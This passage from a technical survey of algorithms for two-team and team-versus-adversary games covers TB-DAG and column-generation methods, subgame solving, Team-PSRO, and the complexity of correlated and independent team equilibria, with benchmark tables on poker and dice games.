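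In subgame solving, players start from a rough strategy for the full game, called a blueprint, and improve it during play for the part they have reached. *Subgame Solving in Adversarial Team Games* (Zhang, Carminati and colleagues, 2022) adapts this method to teams without expanding the full TB-DAG. If the blueprint uses few joint plans, the algorithm takes polynomial time, apart from the NP-hard step of finding best replies.

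### Why the exponent cannot go away

No representation can be small for every game unless P = NP. Carminati and colleagues use the problem of finding a clique to show that, in general, we probably can't even confine the exponential growth to k, which would mean a running time of some function of k multiplied by a fixed power of the tree's size. The TB-DAG doesn't achieve this because its bound raises b + 1 to the power k + 1, and b can be as large as the tree allows.

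A clique of size c in a network is a set of c points that are all directly connected to each other. To turn the search for one into a game for two teammates and no adversary:

1. Chance picks two numbers between 1 and c, which may be equal, and shows one to each teammate.
2. Each teammate names a point of the network without seeing the other's number or answer.
3. If the numbers are equal, the team wins if both name the same point. If the numbers differ, it wins if the two named points are directly connected.

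If the network has a clique of size c, the teammates can win every time by numbering its points from 1 to c in advance and each naming the point that matches the number they are given. Conversely, suppose a joint plan always wins. The teammates must give the same answer whenever they have the same number, so they share one list of c points. Chance might pick any two numbers, so any two points on the list must be directly connected, which makes the list a clique.

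Each teammate has c information sets, so the information complexity k is at most 2c. The number of actions is the number of points in the network. With 1,000 points and c = 10, the tree has about 100 million endings, but there are about 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten points to search. An algorithm whose running time was a function of k times a fixed power of the tree's size could find cliques in a function of c times a fixed power of the network's size, which most researchers think is impossible.

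Splitting the choice of a point into two-way choices does not help here because neither teammate sees what the other does. The series of choices would create many new information sets that the other teammate could not tell apart, so k would grow instead of b.

A related argument for games where b is small uses the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time exponential in the number of variables, n, on some formulas. In Chu and Halpern's translation of 3-SAT, where player 1 gives a variable a value and player 2 then names a variable, k equals n. An algorithm that solved every team game in time 2^(o(k)) times a polynomial in the size of the tree, where o(k) grows more slowly than k, would therefore contradict the hypothesis. With a fixed number of actions, the TB-DAG already takes time exponential in k, so under this hypothesis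 a better method could reduce the base of the exponential but could not avoid exponential time.

These results are about the worst game for each value of k. A particular game with a large k may still be easy.

### When teammates forget only each other's moves

Carminati and colleagues list three reasons why a team may lack perfect recall: a member doesn't see a teammate's action, a member doesn't know who has moved, or only some members see something revealed by chance or the adversary. A coordinated team can easily cope with unseen actions by teammates, because every member knows the joint plan the team drew and can use it to work out what a teammate did from what that teammate knew.

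Kaneko and Kline defined the relevant condition, A-loss recall, in 1995. A team has A-loss recall if, for any two points in the same information set, one of the following holds:

- the team passed through the same information sets and took the same actions on the way to both points;
- the paths to the two points went through a common earlier information set of the team and took different actions there.

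Anything the team forgets then results from its own earlier actions. The team has A-loss recall in the game where a player goes left or right and then moves again without knowing which way they went. It does not in the signalling game, because the paths to the two points after message 0 split at the chance move that sets the bit, which player 1 sees and player 2 doesn't. Teams in Goofspiel have A-loss recall because everyone sees the prize cards.

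Kaneko and Kline also described complete inflation, a procedure that splits an information set in two if no joint plan can reach points in both parts. In the left-or-right game, a plan that goes left can never reach the point on the right, so the procedure gives each point its own information set. This gives a coordinated team no new options, because someone who knows the plan already knows which point it leads to. If a team has A-loss recall, repeated splitting gives its coordinator perfect recall. The ordinary sequence form can then describe all the team's strategies in space proportional to the size of the tree.

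The two earlier routes needed inflation as a separate first step, but the TB-DAG doesn't, because its observations already reflect the team's own plan. Zhang and colleagues prove that inflating the game first leaves the TB-DAG unchanged, so the method takes polynomial time whenever both sides have A-loss recall. This result depends on the shared draw. If teammates randomise independently, they cannot infer each other's actions, and finding the best strategy can remain hard even with A-loss recall.

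Zhang and Sandholm measure how far a team is from this easy case by its reachable width, w, the largest number of points in one public state that a single joint plan can reach. After they merge points that no team member can tell apart and inflate the information sets, w is 1 for a team with A-loss recall. In general, the size of their linear program is at most on the order of |H| W^(w+1), where W is roughly the size of the largest group of unknowns in the tree decomposition.

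Some games lack A-loss recall only because of the order in which the tree lists the moves. Suppose chance picks a number from 1 to 20, player 1 sees it and chooses left or right, and player 2 then chooses left or right without seeing anything. Player 2's information set links all 20 numbers, so the coordinator needs a prescription that gives player 1 an action for each number. There are 2^20 such prescriptions, or about a million. Neither player sees the other's move, so we can put player 2's choice first without changing the game. The coordinator then chooses player 2's action, observes the number, and has only two prescriptions for player 1, or 80 in total across both of player 2's actions and all 20 numbers.

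According to Zhang and Sandholm, triangle-free games are roughly those where such a reordering produces A-loss recall. The consistency constraints on correlation plans are exact for these games. The TB-DAG keeps the original order of moves, so it can be exponentially large for a triangle-free game that can be solved in polynomial time with a linear program over pairs of sequences. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether one construction could handle both cases.

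## Which methods work on which games?

The TB-DAG works best when teammates have little private information, even if the game is long, while column generation works best on short games, even if there is a lot of private information. A method from 2024 combines the two and solves some games that neither can solve alone. All three can find a TMECor to high accuracy, but only in games far smaller than bridge or full-sized poker. For larger games, researchers use approximations with weaker guarantees.

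### The 2026 comparison

Carminati and colleagues compared the two approaches on three-player Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and liar's dice, with two teammates against one adversary. They solved the TB-DAG with a fast variant of CFR, which places a small learning rule at each decision point. For column generation, they used the two-sided version that Brian Zhang and colleagues developed in 2022. Each run was limited to six hours and 60 GB of memory. The commercial solver used for column generation could run on four processor threads, while CFR ran on one.

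The table gives the time each method took to reach an accuracy of 0.0001, including preparation. The information complexity k measures how unevenly information is spread across the team.

| Game | Nodes | k | Edges in the team's TB-DAG | TB-DAG with CFR | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 6 ranks | 3,001 | 12 | 337,000 | 1.2 s | 0.1 s |
| Kuhn poker, 8 ranks | 8,401 | 16 | 15.6 million | 1 min 38 s | 0.3 s |
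| Kuhn poker, 12 ranks | 33,001 | 24 | – | out of memory | 1.4 s |
| Leduc poker, 3 ranks, 1 bet per round | 12,688 | 6 | 49,000 | 0.5 s | 46 s |
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks, 1 bet per round | 98,606 | 10 | 3.5 million | 21 s | 28 min |
| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, 2 bets per round | 15,659 | 4 | 46,000 | 0.2 s | 19 s |
| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, 5 bets per round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 4.2 million | 43 s | over 6 h |
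| Liar's dice, 3 faces | 27,622 | 6 | 216,000 | 1.2 s | 11 s |
| Liar's dice, 4 faces | 524,225 | 8 | 13.7 million | 2 min 31 s | 3 h 19 min |

The size of the game tree is a poor guide to which method will work best. The TB-DAG fails on a Kuhn game with 33,001 nodes but solves a Leduc game about 40 times as large in under a minute.

A hand of Kuhn poker ends after a few moves, but each teammate may hold any card in the deck. Between six and eight ranks, each extra rank makes the TB-DAG about seven times as large. At that rate, the twelve-rank game would need more than 30 billion edges, or over 250 GB at eight bytes per edge. Column generation avoids this problem because its integer program for finding a best reply stays small, with only 97 sequences for each teammate.

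In Leduc poker, raising the limit from two bets per round to five makes hands longer without giving any player more private cards. With two ranks, k stays at 4, while the tree becomes 83 times as large and the TB-DAG 91 times as large. Column generation is affected much more, because each teammate now has about 123,000 sequences and every iteration has to solve an integer program over them.

In the same experiments, merging repeated beliefs made the TB-DAG much smaller than the belief game, which keeps every history separate. For Kuhn poker with eight ranks, the belief game has 618 million nodes, while the team's TB-DAG has 1.8 million vertices and 15.6 million edges. For liar's dice with four faces, the belief game was too large to build within the limits.

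The column generation code handles only three-player games, so Carminati and colleagues give no comparison for larger teams. The TB-DAG did well on the larger teams they tried. In six-player liar's dice with two-sided dice, it took 15 seconds for three players against three and 1 minute 42 seconds for five against one. The game tree is the same in both cases, but k rises from 6 to 10 because the larger team has more private dice.

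### Building only part of the TB-DAG

*DAG-Based Column Generation for Adversarial Team Games* (Zhang, An and Zeng, 2024) combines the two approaches. Its method starts with a small part of the TB-DAG and solves the linear program for that part alone. It then finds the team's best reply in the original game tree, converts this reply into beliefs and prescriptions, and adds any that are missing.

This can take far fewer rounds because the program can recombine pieces of the plans it has already added. Suppose the adversary picks one of 20 games of rock-paper-scissors and makes a hidden move in it. One team member sees which game it is and replies, and the other has nothing to do. The team has 3^20 joint plans, or about 3.5 billion, but its TB-DAG contains only 60 replies, three for each game. The plans "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" together contain all 60. Once the method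 has added those three plans, the team can play any of the 3.5 billion.

Every plan the method adds, even a poorly chosen one, contains at least one new reply. The linear program can already use any plan made only of old replies, so adding one could not improve the solution. The first plan supplies 20 of the 60 replies, so the method adds at most 41 plans, including the first. The general bound for ordinary column generation is all 3.5 billion plans.

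The same argument bounds the number of rounds in any game by roughly the size of the full TB-DAG. That size may still be exponential, but it can be exponentially smaller than the number of joint plans.

Earlier column generation methods let one teammate randomise, which made best replies easier to find, but in this method randomising would make the converted replies too large. If a player in twelve-rank Kuhn poker randomises with every card, a single belief needs all 4,096 prescriptions instead of the one that a pure plan needs. Zhang and colleagues therefore require every teammate to follow a pure plan, and prove that the converted reply then takes space at most proportional to the original tree. They keep the integer program efficient by adding consistency constraints on combinations of the teammates' sequences. For larger teams, they use only combinations of sequences that occur together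 in the tree, which avoids an exponential number of constraints.

They tested the method with 16 GB of memory and a ten-hour limit. These are the results for three-player Kuhn poker with eight ranks, as the rules allow more bets and the hands become longer:

| Bets allowed | DAG-based column generation | One-sided column generation | Two-sided column generation | Linear program on the whole TB-DAG |
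|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 s | 3 s | 1.3 s | out of memory |
| 2 | 52 s | 2 min 15 s | 51 s | out of memory |
| 3 | 3 min 23 s | 44 min | 4 min 32 s | out of memory |
| 4 | 10 min 42 s | over 10 h | out of memory | out of memory |

In the shortest game, converting the replies takes more work than it saves. With three bets, the new method needs 166 rounds, compared with 1,482 for one-sided column generation.

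In Leduc poker with three ranks, the whole TB-DAG is small, and solving it directly took 0.75 seconds, compared with 34 seconds for the fastest version of the new method. With seven ranks, the new method took 37 minutes, and none of the earlier methods finished.

How much faster Zhang and colleagues' method is on large games depends on which earlier method it is compared with, so their description of it as at least two orders of magnitude faster than the best earlier ones holds for only some comparisons. In Leduc poker with six ranks, the new method took under six minutes, while one-sided column generation did not finish in ten hours. But two-sided column generation took 57 minutes and the linear program on the whole TB-DAG took 24 minutes, so the new method was only about four times as fast as the fastest of these.

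It is also unclear how the method compares with CFR on the TB-DAG. Zhang and colleagues solved the whole TB-DAG only as a linear program, which usually needs more memory than CFR. Carminati and colleagues did not compare against the 2024 method, and they list combining the TB-DAG with column generation as future work.

### Improving a strategy during play

Subgame solving, which improves a rough blueprint strategy during play, helped programs reach superhuman strength in two-player poker before Brian Zhang and colleagues adapted it to teams. The team may improve its play in the situations it considers likely but worsen it in others, and the adversary could then steer the game towards those. To prevent this, the method lets the adversary choose which of its own possible beliefs the refinement should start from. For each choice, the method subtracts the payoff that the blueprint already guarantees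 there. The team then looks for the strategy with the largest worst-case improvement. Keeping the blueprint gives an improvement of zero everywhere, so the best worst-case improvement is never negative.

If the team does this at every stage of the game, its final strategy is guaranteed to be no easier to exploit than the blueprint, though it may not be close to a TMECor.

In the tests, column generation computed the blueprint, stopping after ten minutes or when the error fell to a tenth of the payoff range, whichever came first. At each move, the team had about as much time as five rounds of column generation would take on the whole game. The table shows the team's payoff against an adversary who makes the best reply.

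| Game | Blueprint | After refinement | Best possible | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 12 ranks | −0.064 | −0.024 | −0.014 | 79% |
| Leduc poker, 2 ranks, 5 bets per round | −6.671 | −1.151 | 0.953 | 72% |
| Liar's dice, 4 faces | 0.139 | 0.241 | 0.284 | 70% |
| Bridge endgame, 50 possible deals | 0.352 | 0.509 | 0.600 | 63% |
| Bridge endgame, 100 possible deals | 0.495 | 0.514 | 0.710 | 8.5% |

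Across the 16 test games, refinement closed 65% of the gap on average, and 39% when there was only enough time for one round per move. The remaining gap can still be large. In the Leduc game, the refined team loses more than one unit per hand in a game it could win. The blueprints were deliberately weak, and the games were chosen to be small enough that the best possible payoff was known. The tests therefore show that refinement helps, but not yet that it works at the scale of real poker.

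Another way to get a blueprint is abstraction, which means solving a simplified game that treats similar situations as the same. In 2022, Carminati and colleagues introduced what they believe were the first abstractions for team games, and found that these abstractions made the tree much smaller with a small loss in payoff.

### Learning the best replies

Some games have trees too large to write down, but programs can still learn by playing them many times. Two early attempts at this for teams, STAC and SIMS, trained the teammates to use a shared random signal. According to Carminati and colleagues, STAC is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and SIMS is guaranteed to reach one only in a particular class of games.

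*Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games* (McAleer, Farina and colleagues, 2023) keeps the structure of column generation but replaces the exact best reply with an approximate one that neural networks learn by trial and error. Each team has a list of joint policies, each made up of one policy per member. The algorithm plays sample games between the listed policies to estimate their payoffs, then calculates the best probabilities for each team's list. Each team then trains a new joint policy against the other's current mixture and adds it to its list. During training, the part of the system that evaluates positions can see everyone's information, but each member's policy uses only what that member will know in a real game.

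If every learned reply is nearly as good as the true best reply, the final mixture is an approximate TMECor. In a large game, nobody can check this condition, because finding the true best reply is too hard. The algorithm measures how much the learned replies gain against the current mixtures, but this gain is only a lower bound on how exploitable the teams are, because the learning algorithm may miss a better reply.

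A variant called Mix-and-Match also lets a team combine members' policies from different replies. With two members and ten learned pairs, this gives 100 combinations. On small versions of Kuhn poker and liar's dice, where the researchers could compute exact replies, the variant needed fewer rounds than the original method but took longer overall, because it had to estimate many more payoffs. Both methods needed fewer best replies than fictitious team-play to reach a given accuracy. But in Kuhn poker the error eventually stopped falling, even with exact replies.

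The large test was a four-player version of Google Research Football, a simulated football game, modified so that each player could not see two of the opponents. Team-PSRO beat self-play, in which a team trains against the latest version of its opponent, and Mix-and-Match did better still. The measures were a rating based on match results, the goal difference against the game's built-in opponent, and a comparison between the lists of policies. These show which methods play better, but not how close any of them is to a TMECor.

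Later work has tried to strengthen the learned replies or reduce the computation they require. *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024) proposes H-PSRO, a method for teams whose members differ from one another. For a competitive version of the video game StarCraft, the paper's website reports that H-PSRO won 59% of games against one learning method and 85% against another, compared with 20% and 10% for Team-PSRO. Again, these results do not rule out an opponent that could easily beat H-PSRO.

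*Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (2024) limits how teammates may coordinate. They update their policies one at a time, each accounting for the policies already updated, which guarantees that the team's reward never falls between updates. Users can set how much the teammates coordinate, accepting a lower payoff in return for faster training. The method therefore targets a restricted equilibrium, which may give the team a lower payoff than a TMECor.

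### Larger teams

*A Generic Multi-Player Transformation Algorithm* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a much smaller two-player game for teams of up to four against one adversary. The coordinator acts for one teammate at a time. Before it first acts for a teammate, an extra chance move lists the private cards the teammate might hold. The coordinator then chooses a single action for each card, instead of a prescription that covers every card at once.

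For five-player Kuhn poker with six ranks, this expands the game tree from 116,000 nodes to 1.8 million, and CFR+ solved the larger tree in about 51 minutes. Five-player Leduc poker with three ranks took almost 40 hours.

Qiu and colleagues state that an equilibrium of the new game is always equivalent to a TMECor of the original, which is hard to reconcile with the hardness results. When a team has two members who each move once, as in Chu and Halpern's satisfiability game, the transformation makes the tree only polynomially larger. If the new game were always equivalent and its coordinator had perfect recall, the sequence form would solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. The proof shows that the team's strategies can be translated into the new game, but not that real teammates could play every strategy available to the new coordinator. The running times can therefore be safely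 read only as times for solving the new game.

The speed comparison also uses a weak baseline, an earlier coordinator method that keeps repeated histories separate. Qiu and colleagues found that their method solved three-player Kuhn poker with six ranks in 144 seconds, while the baseline took over 27 hours, more than 690 times as long. In the 2026 comparison, on a different machine, the TB-DAG solved the same game in 1.2 seconds.

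When a team has so many similar members that no individual matters much, the game can be simplified in a different way. *Zero-Sum Games between Mean-Field Teams* (Guan, Afshari and Tsiotras, 2024) approximates two large teams by teams with infinitely many members, then replaces each team with a coordinator. This method suits large swarms better than card games, where a team has only a few members and each one's private cards matter.

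### Bridge, pursuit and other applications

Bridge would be a natural test because partners must exchange information through public bids and plays. McAleer and colleagues wrote in 2023 that existing algorithms could not compete with expert humans at bridge, and named superhuman play as a goal for their method. Researchers have so far tested the equilibrium methods only on simplified endgames with a few cards or a limited number of deals.

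In network security games, a team, such as a group of police officers, tries to catch someone escaping through a road network. Long pursuits and officers who see different things would make these games hard for the exact methods. *GraphChase* (2025) is a common platform and benchmark for versions set in cities, which should make it easier to compare algorithms on games other than poker and dice.

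Recent work also questions two assumptions behind the TMECor. One is that the team knows the probabilities of all the chance moves. *Beyond Bayesian Nash* (2026) instead looks for strategies with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the difference between what a team gets and what it could have got if it had known the true situation.

The other assumption is that teammates want exactly the same thing. *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which two allies get 6 each if both hold back. If only one holds back, the other gets 7, and if neither does, both get 0. Under a plan that maximizes only their average payoff, both hold back, but each then has a reason to disobey. Zhang also requires each ally to want to follow the plan, and shows that a linear program can find the best such plan in polynomial time for a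 class of zero-sum games that includes those where teammates have identical payoffs. These results cover only one-shot games, and Zhang leaves game trees for future work.

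## Would the problem be easier if teammates shared less, or more?

In a TMECor, teammates share a random draw before play and nothing afterwards. Without the draw, each teammate's strategy is short to write down, but the best combination is still hard to find. If teammates can talk privately during play, linear programming finds their best strategy in polynomial time.

| What teammates share | One-shot game, one adversary | Game tree, one adversary | Game tree, two teams |
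|---|---|---|---|
| no draw and no talk (TME) | NP-hard | NP-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| a draw before play (TMECor) | polynomial | NP-complete | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| private talk during play | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |

The one-shot column measures difficulty against the size of the payoff table, and the other two against the size of the tree.

### Few unknowns, but products of them

Some teams cannot use a shared draw. Celli and Gatti give the example of security agencies that guard the same site but whose rules forbid sharing information. Members of such a team randomise independently, and each has perfect recall, so one sequence-form vector per member describes everything the team can do. In three-player Kuhn poker with twelve ranks, each of the two teammates needs a vector of 97 numbers, whereas a distribution over joint plans needs one number for each of 2.8 × 10^23 plans.

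Celli and Gatti's program for a TME treats the adversary just as the program for a TMECor does. The difference is in how it calculates the probability that the team's strategy allows an ending z, which for two teammates is now

r₁(s₁(z)) × r₂(s₂(z)),

where r₁ and r₂ are the members' vectors and s₁(z) and s₂(z) are their sequences on the way to z. Because the program multiplies unknowns together, it is no longer linear.

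When teammates randomize independently, their expected payoff isn't a concave function of their strategies. A function is concave if its value halfway between any two points is never below the average of its values at those points. Suppose two teammates, with no adversary, each turn a penny to heads or tails and get 1 if the pennies match and 0 otherwise. They get 1 if both always choose heads, and 1 if both always choose tails. Halfway between these strategies, each tosses their own penny, and they get only ½ on average.

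This causes trouble for methods that look for small improvements. Basilico and colleagues tested one that uses a linear program to find one member's best strategy while the teammates' strategies stay fixed, then repeats. If both teammates start by tossing their pennies, the method stops at once, because neither can do better than ½ while the other tosses. In the version where an adversary's penny must match too, the method stays at 0 if both teammates start on tails, although ¼ is possible. The adversary can choose heads, and then no change by one teammate alone makes all three match. On random one-shot games with three players, though, the method came very close to the best strategies that a much slower global solver found.

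### Irrational probabilities and the order of play

A linear program with rational inputs always has a rational solution if it has one at all. The best independent strategy may need irrational probabilities. In an example that Basilico and colleagues corrected from earlier work, the team plays the three-penny game but gets 1 if all three pennies show heads and 2 if all three show tails. If the teammates choose heads with probabilities p and q, they can guarantee the smaller of

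pq and 2(1 − p)(1 − q).

For a fixed sum p + q, both products are largest when p = q, so the teammates should use the same probability. Setting p² equal to 2(1 − p)² gives p = 2 − √2, or about 0.586, and a guaranteed payoff of 6 − 4√2, or about 0.343. A coordinated team would choose two heads with probability 2/3 and two tails with probability 1/3, which guarantees a payoff of 2/3.

The order of commitment also matters in this example. If the adversary commits first, its best strategy is to choose heads with probability 2/3. The team then gets 2/3 by always choosing two heads, without a random draw. In any game against a single adversary with perfect recall, once the adversary's strategy is fixed, some joint plan is a best reply, so an independent team does as well as a coordinated one. By the minimax theorem, a coordinated team gets the same value whichever side commits first, so the amount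 an independent team loses by committing first is exactly what it loses by not having a shared draw.

### How hard it is to find a TME

In a one-shot game, removing the teammates' shared random draw makes an easy problem hard. The payoff table already has an entry for every joint plan, so a coordinated team can solve a linear program about the size of the table. For independent teammates, Borgs and colleagues showed in 2010 that even approximating the value is hard. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time method can always get within 3/m² of the value when two teammates face an adversary, each player has m actions, and all payoffs are 0 or 1.

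A coarser approximation takes less time, though still a lot. Hansen and colleagues showed in 2008 that, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a team can get within ε of its best guarantee if each member picks at random from a list of about ln m/(2ε²) actions, which may include repeats. An algorithm can therefore try every combination of lists. Basilico and colleagues calculate more than 2^87 combinations for two teammates with ten actions each and an error of 0.1.

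The problem would be much easier if the team accepted any Nash equilibrium. According to *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025), an algorithm can find an approximate one in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε. But that equilibrium may be far worse for the team than a TME.

For game trees, Carminati and colleagues ask whether the team's value is at least v or below v − ε, where the small margin ε avoids irrational probabilities. Against one adversary with perfect recall, this question is NP-complete. A short proof of a "yes" answer lists each member's move probabilities, rounded to enough digits. If the tree has N nodes and rounding changes each probability by at most δ, the payoff changes by O(N²δ), so a manageable number of digits is enough. An algorithm can then check the payoff these probabilities guarantee by finding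 the adversary's best reply.

When the adversary is also a team, finding that best reply is NP-hard. The problem is then to decide whether the first team has a strategy that does well enough against every joint plan of the second, which Carminati and colleagues prove is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. With a shared draw, the ellipsoid method brings the problem down to Δ₂ᴾ, but it requires a set of strategies that contains all its averages.

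The hardness proof starts from a logical formula with two groups of variables, X and Y. The formula is true if at least one of its several terms holds, and each term requires up to three variables to have particular values. The problem is to decide whether some assignment to X makes the formula true for every assignment to Y. In the game, chance gives each of the first team's three members a variable from X, and each of the second team's three members a variable from Y. All six players declare values separately. A team receives a large penalty if its members disagree about the same variable, and the first team gets 1 if the declared values make a term true.

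Suppose the formula is

(x and y) or (not x and not y).

The first team wants x to match y. No fixed value of x works against both values of y, so the answer to the logical problem is no. A coordinated team could still toss a coin for x before play, have all its members declare the result, and win half the time. Teammates who randomise separately would sometimes contradict each other and incur the penalty. If the penalty is large enough, an independent team must therefore choose one fixed assignment, and the game's value is positive only if some assignment to X works against every assignment to Y.

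The problem stays Σ₂ᴾ-complete without chance moves, even if the first team has A-loss recall, the condition that makes a coordinated team easy to handle against a single adversary.

### How much payoff the team loses

As we saw, a shared draw in a one-shot game with payoffs between 0 and 1 multiplies the team's value by at most m^(n−2), where there are n players in total and each has m actions. Basilico and colleagues prove this by converting a coordinated strategy into an independent one. The first member plays each action as often as in the coordinated strategy. Every other member chooses with equal probability among the actions they sometimes play in the coordinated strategy.

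If the coordinated strategy uses a joint plan with probability μ, the first member plays their part of it with probability at least μ, and each of the other n − 2 members plays theirs with probability at least 1/m. Because the members act independently, the team plays that joint plan with probability at least μ/m^(n−2). No payoff is negative, so the independent team keeps at least 1/m^(n−2) of the coordinated strategy's value.

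The method can do much better than its guarantee. In the penny game that pays 2 for tails, the first teammate chooses heads with probability 2/3 and the second tosses a fair coin. This guarantees the team a payoff of 1/3, close to the best independent payoff of 0.343.

In random one-shot games, the average loss was also small. With three players, the coordinated value settled at about 1.15 times the independent value as the number of actions grew. But in games where firms compete on price, one of the special classes that Basilico and colleagues tested, coordination seemed to matter more as the number of actions increased.

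The loss is much larger in the tree version of matching pennies, where the ratio is a quarter of the number of endings. In that game, nine teammates can guarantee ½ with a shared draw but only 1/512 without one.

### An algorithm for TME

Zhang, An and Subrahmanian (2022), in *Correlation-Based Algorithm for Team-Maxmin Equilibrium in Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games*, speed up the search for a TME by adding constraints that every independent strategy already satisfies. A global solver usually starts by replacing each product r₁r₂ with a new unknown x and imposing only the limits

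x ≥ 0, x ≥ r₁ + r₂ − 1, x ≤ r₁ and x ≤ r₂.

This gives a linear program whose optimum is an upper bound on the team's value. The solver then uses branch and bound, but splits the range of a probability instead of setting an unknown to 0 or 1. For example, if r₁ must lie between 0.4 and 0.6, then x must lie between 0.4r₂ and 0.6r₂.

These limits apply to each product separately, which loosens the bounds, as it did in the early programs for finding a best reply. Zhang and colleagues again tighten the bounds with the consistency constraints on correlation plans.

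The first upper bound still cannot fall below the coordinated value. The four limits hold for the probability that any two events occur together, so every coordinated strategy satisfies them, along with the consistency constraints. In the signalling game, where player 1 tells player 2 a bit while the adversary listens, the first bound is therefore 0, although independent teammates can guarantee only −½. The solver has to close the remaining gap by splitting ranges.

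The table gives running times for three-player Kuhn poker. The earlier method, from 2020, approximates the probabilities digit by digit with whole-number unknowns.

| Ranks | Products | With consistency constraints | Same solver without them | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 132 | 0.1 s | over 10 h | 0.2 s |
| 6 | 330 | 0.3 s | over 10 h | 4.3 h |
| 8 | 616 | 37 s | over 10 h | over 10 h |
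| 12 | 1,452 | 4 min 33 s | over 10 h | over 10 h |
| 13 | 1,716 | 1.5 h | over 10 h | over 10 h |

Zhang and colleagues describe their algorithm as about four orders of magnitude faster than the earlier one. That figure comes from the six-rank game, since the two algorithms were nearly equally fast on the four-rank game and the earlier one did not finish on the larger games.

Finding a coordinated strategy is still much faster in practice. Column generation took 1.4 seconds on the twelve-rank game in the 2026 comparison, which used a different machine. In Leduc poker with three ranks and two cards of each, the TME algorithm took 141 seconds to bring its upper and lower bounds within 30% of each other, and did not reach its usual accuracy of 0.01% in ten hours.

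Zhang and colleagues also identify a class of games in which an algorithm can find a TME in polynomial time. In these games, whenever a team member has a real choice, only one combination of the team's earlier sequences can have led there. This essentially means that the team's coordinator has perfect recall, so by Kuhn's theorem a shared draw would not help the team. One example is an online version of the card game DouDizhu in which allied players can see each other's cards. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such games are relatively rare.

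### Partial sharing and endless games

Sometimes only part of a team can share a random draw. *Dicey Games* (2026) studies this case. In one example, three teammates win only if they all match an adversary's penny. They win with probability 1/8 if each tosses a coin separately, 1/4 if two share a toss, and 1/2 if all three do.

In games that can go on forever, an independent team has another way to make up for the missing shared draw. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes two robots trying to get through a guarded door. In each round, each robot crosses or hides, and the guard scans one of them. If exactly one robot crosses and the guard scans the other, the team wins. If the guard scans the robot that crosses, the team can try again. If both cross, they collide and the team loses for good.

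With a shared coin, the robots can choose which of them will cross in each round. They succeed half the time in every round and so are certain to win eventually. Without one, suppose each robot crosses with a small probability ε. In each round, the team wins with probability ε(1 − ε) and loses with probability ε², so its chance of eventually winning is

ε(1 − ε) / (ε(1 − ε) + ε²) = 1 − ε.

Without a shared coin, the robots can get as close to certain of winning as they like, but a higher chance takes more rounds. A 99% chance takes 100 rounds on average, compared with two rounds if they share a coin. They can never reach 100%, because if only one robot might cross in a given round, the guard can scan that one, and if both might cross, they might collide.

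In October 2026, Brice and colleagues showed that deciding whether a team can get arbitrarily close to certainty in such games is NP-complete. With a shared source of randomness, it takes polynomial time. A "yes" answer has a short proof, which records how quickly each action's probability shrinks as ε goes to zero, rather than the probabilities themselves. For the robots, the chance of a collision shrinks like ε² and the chance of success only like ε, so success becomes far more likely than a collision. The proof also includes one reply by the opponent and inequalities confirming that no other reply is worse for the team.

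If the team's goal is instead to stay within a set of safe states forever, the problem is in P. A team that can stay safe with probability arbitrarily close to 1 can also stay safe with probability 1.

Deciding whether the team can win with more than a given probability, such as 70%, may be harder. *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper from the same group, proves that this question is NP-hard and that the team can choose its probabilities from the current state alone. The question therefore reduces to whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, a type of problem that may lie outside NP.

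### Talking during play

Celli and Gatti model communication during play with a mediator for the whole team. Before each move, the team member whose turn it is tells the mediator which information set they have reached. The mediator, who remembers all earlier reports and recommendations, then recommends an action. The adversary hears none of this. Teammates share one payoff, so they have no reason to lie to the mediator or ignore the advice.

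This arrangement, called a TMECom, gives the mediator perfect recall. When one member moves, the mediator still knows what the others saw and did at their earlier moves. In the signalling game, the mediator learns the bit when advising player 1 and still knows it when advising player 2, so the two possible points after message 0 are no longer in the same information set for the team.

An algorithm can make this change to any team game by going through the tree once. At each point where a team member moves, it looks up the member's original information set and the whole team's moves so far. Two points stay in the same information set only if both of these match. Celli and Gatti show that this takes at most on the order of N² steps for a tree with N decision points. The result is a two-player game with perfect recall on the same tree, and the sequence form solves it in polynomial time, however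 many teammates there are. If two teams play each other and each has its own mediator, the same method works for both.

*Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games* (Brian Zhang, 2022) also traces the difficulty to the mediator's memory, in a setting where the mediator advises players with different interests.

Talking raises the team's payoff in some games but not in others. In the signalling game, the shared coin already keeps player 2 fully informed and player 3 uninformed, so the value stays at 0. In the card game where two teammates must raise different hands if both cards are black and the same hand otherwise, talking raises the value from ¾ to 1, because the mediator knows player 1's card and choice by the time player 2 moves and can tell player 2 which hand to raise.

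Celli and Gatti show how large the difference can be in a game where one team member, the spy, sees the adversary's move but has no choices to make. The adversary picks one of ten numbers, and the team wins 1 if the spy's two teammates both name it. With a mediator, the team always wins. With only a shared draw, the spy cannot help, and the other two do best by choosing the same number at random, which wins one time in ten. If they choose separately, they win one time in a hundred.

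With more teammates and two actions per player, the team's value with a mediator can be half the number of endings times its value with independent play. In these spy games, a mediator can improve on a shared draw by a factor as large as the square root of the number of endings.

In Celli and Gatti's random three-player games with 2,048 endings, the ratio between the values with a mediator and with a shared draw averaged below 2. The spy construction gives a ratio of more than 45 for trees of that size. Celli and Gatti call the loss in their experiments extremely small, but at a ratio just under 2 the team would still lose almost half its payoff. The loss grew as the players had less information.

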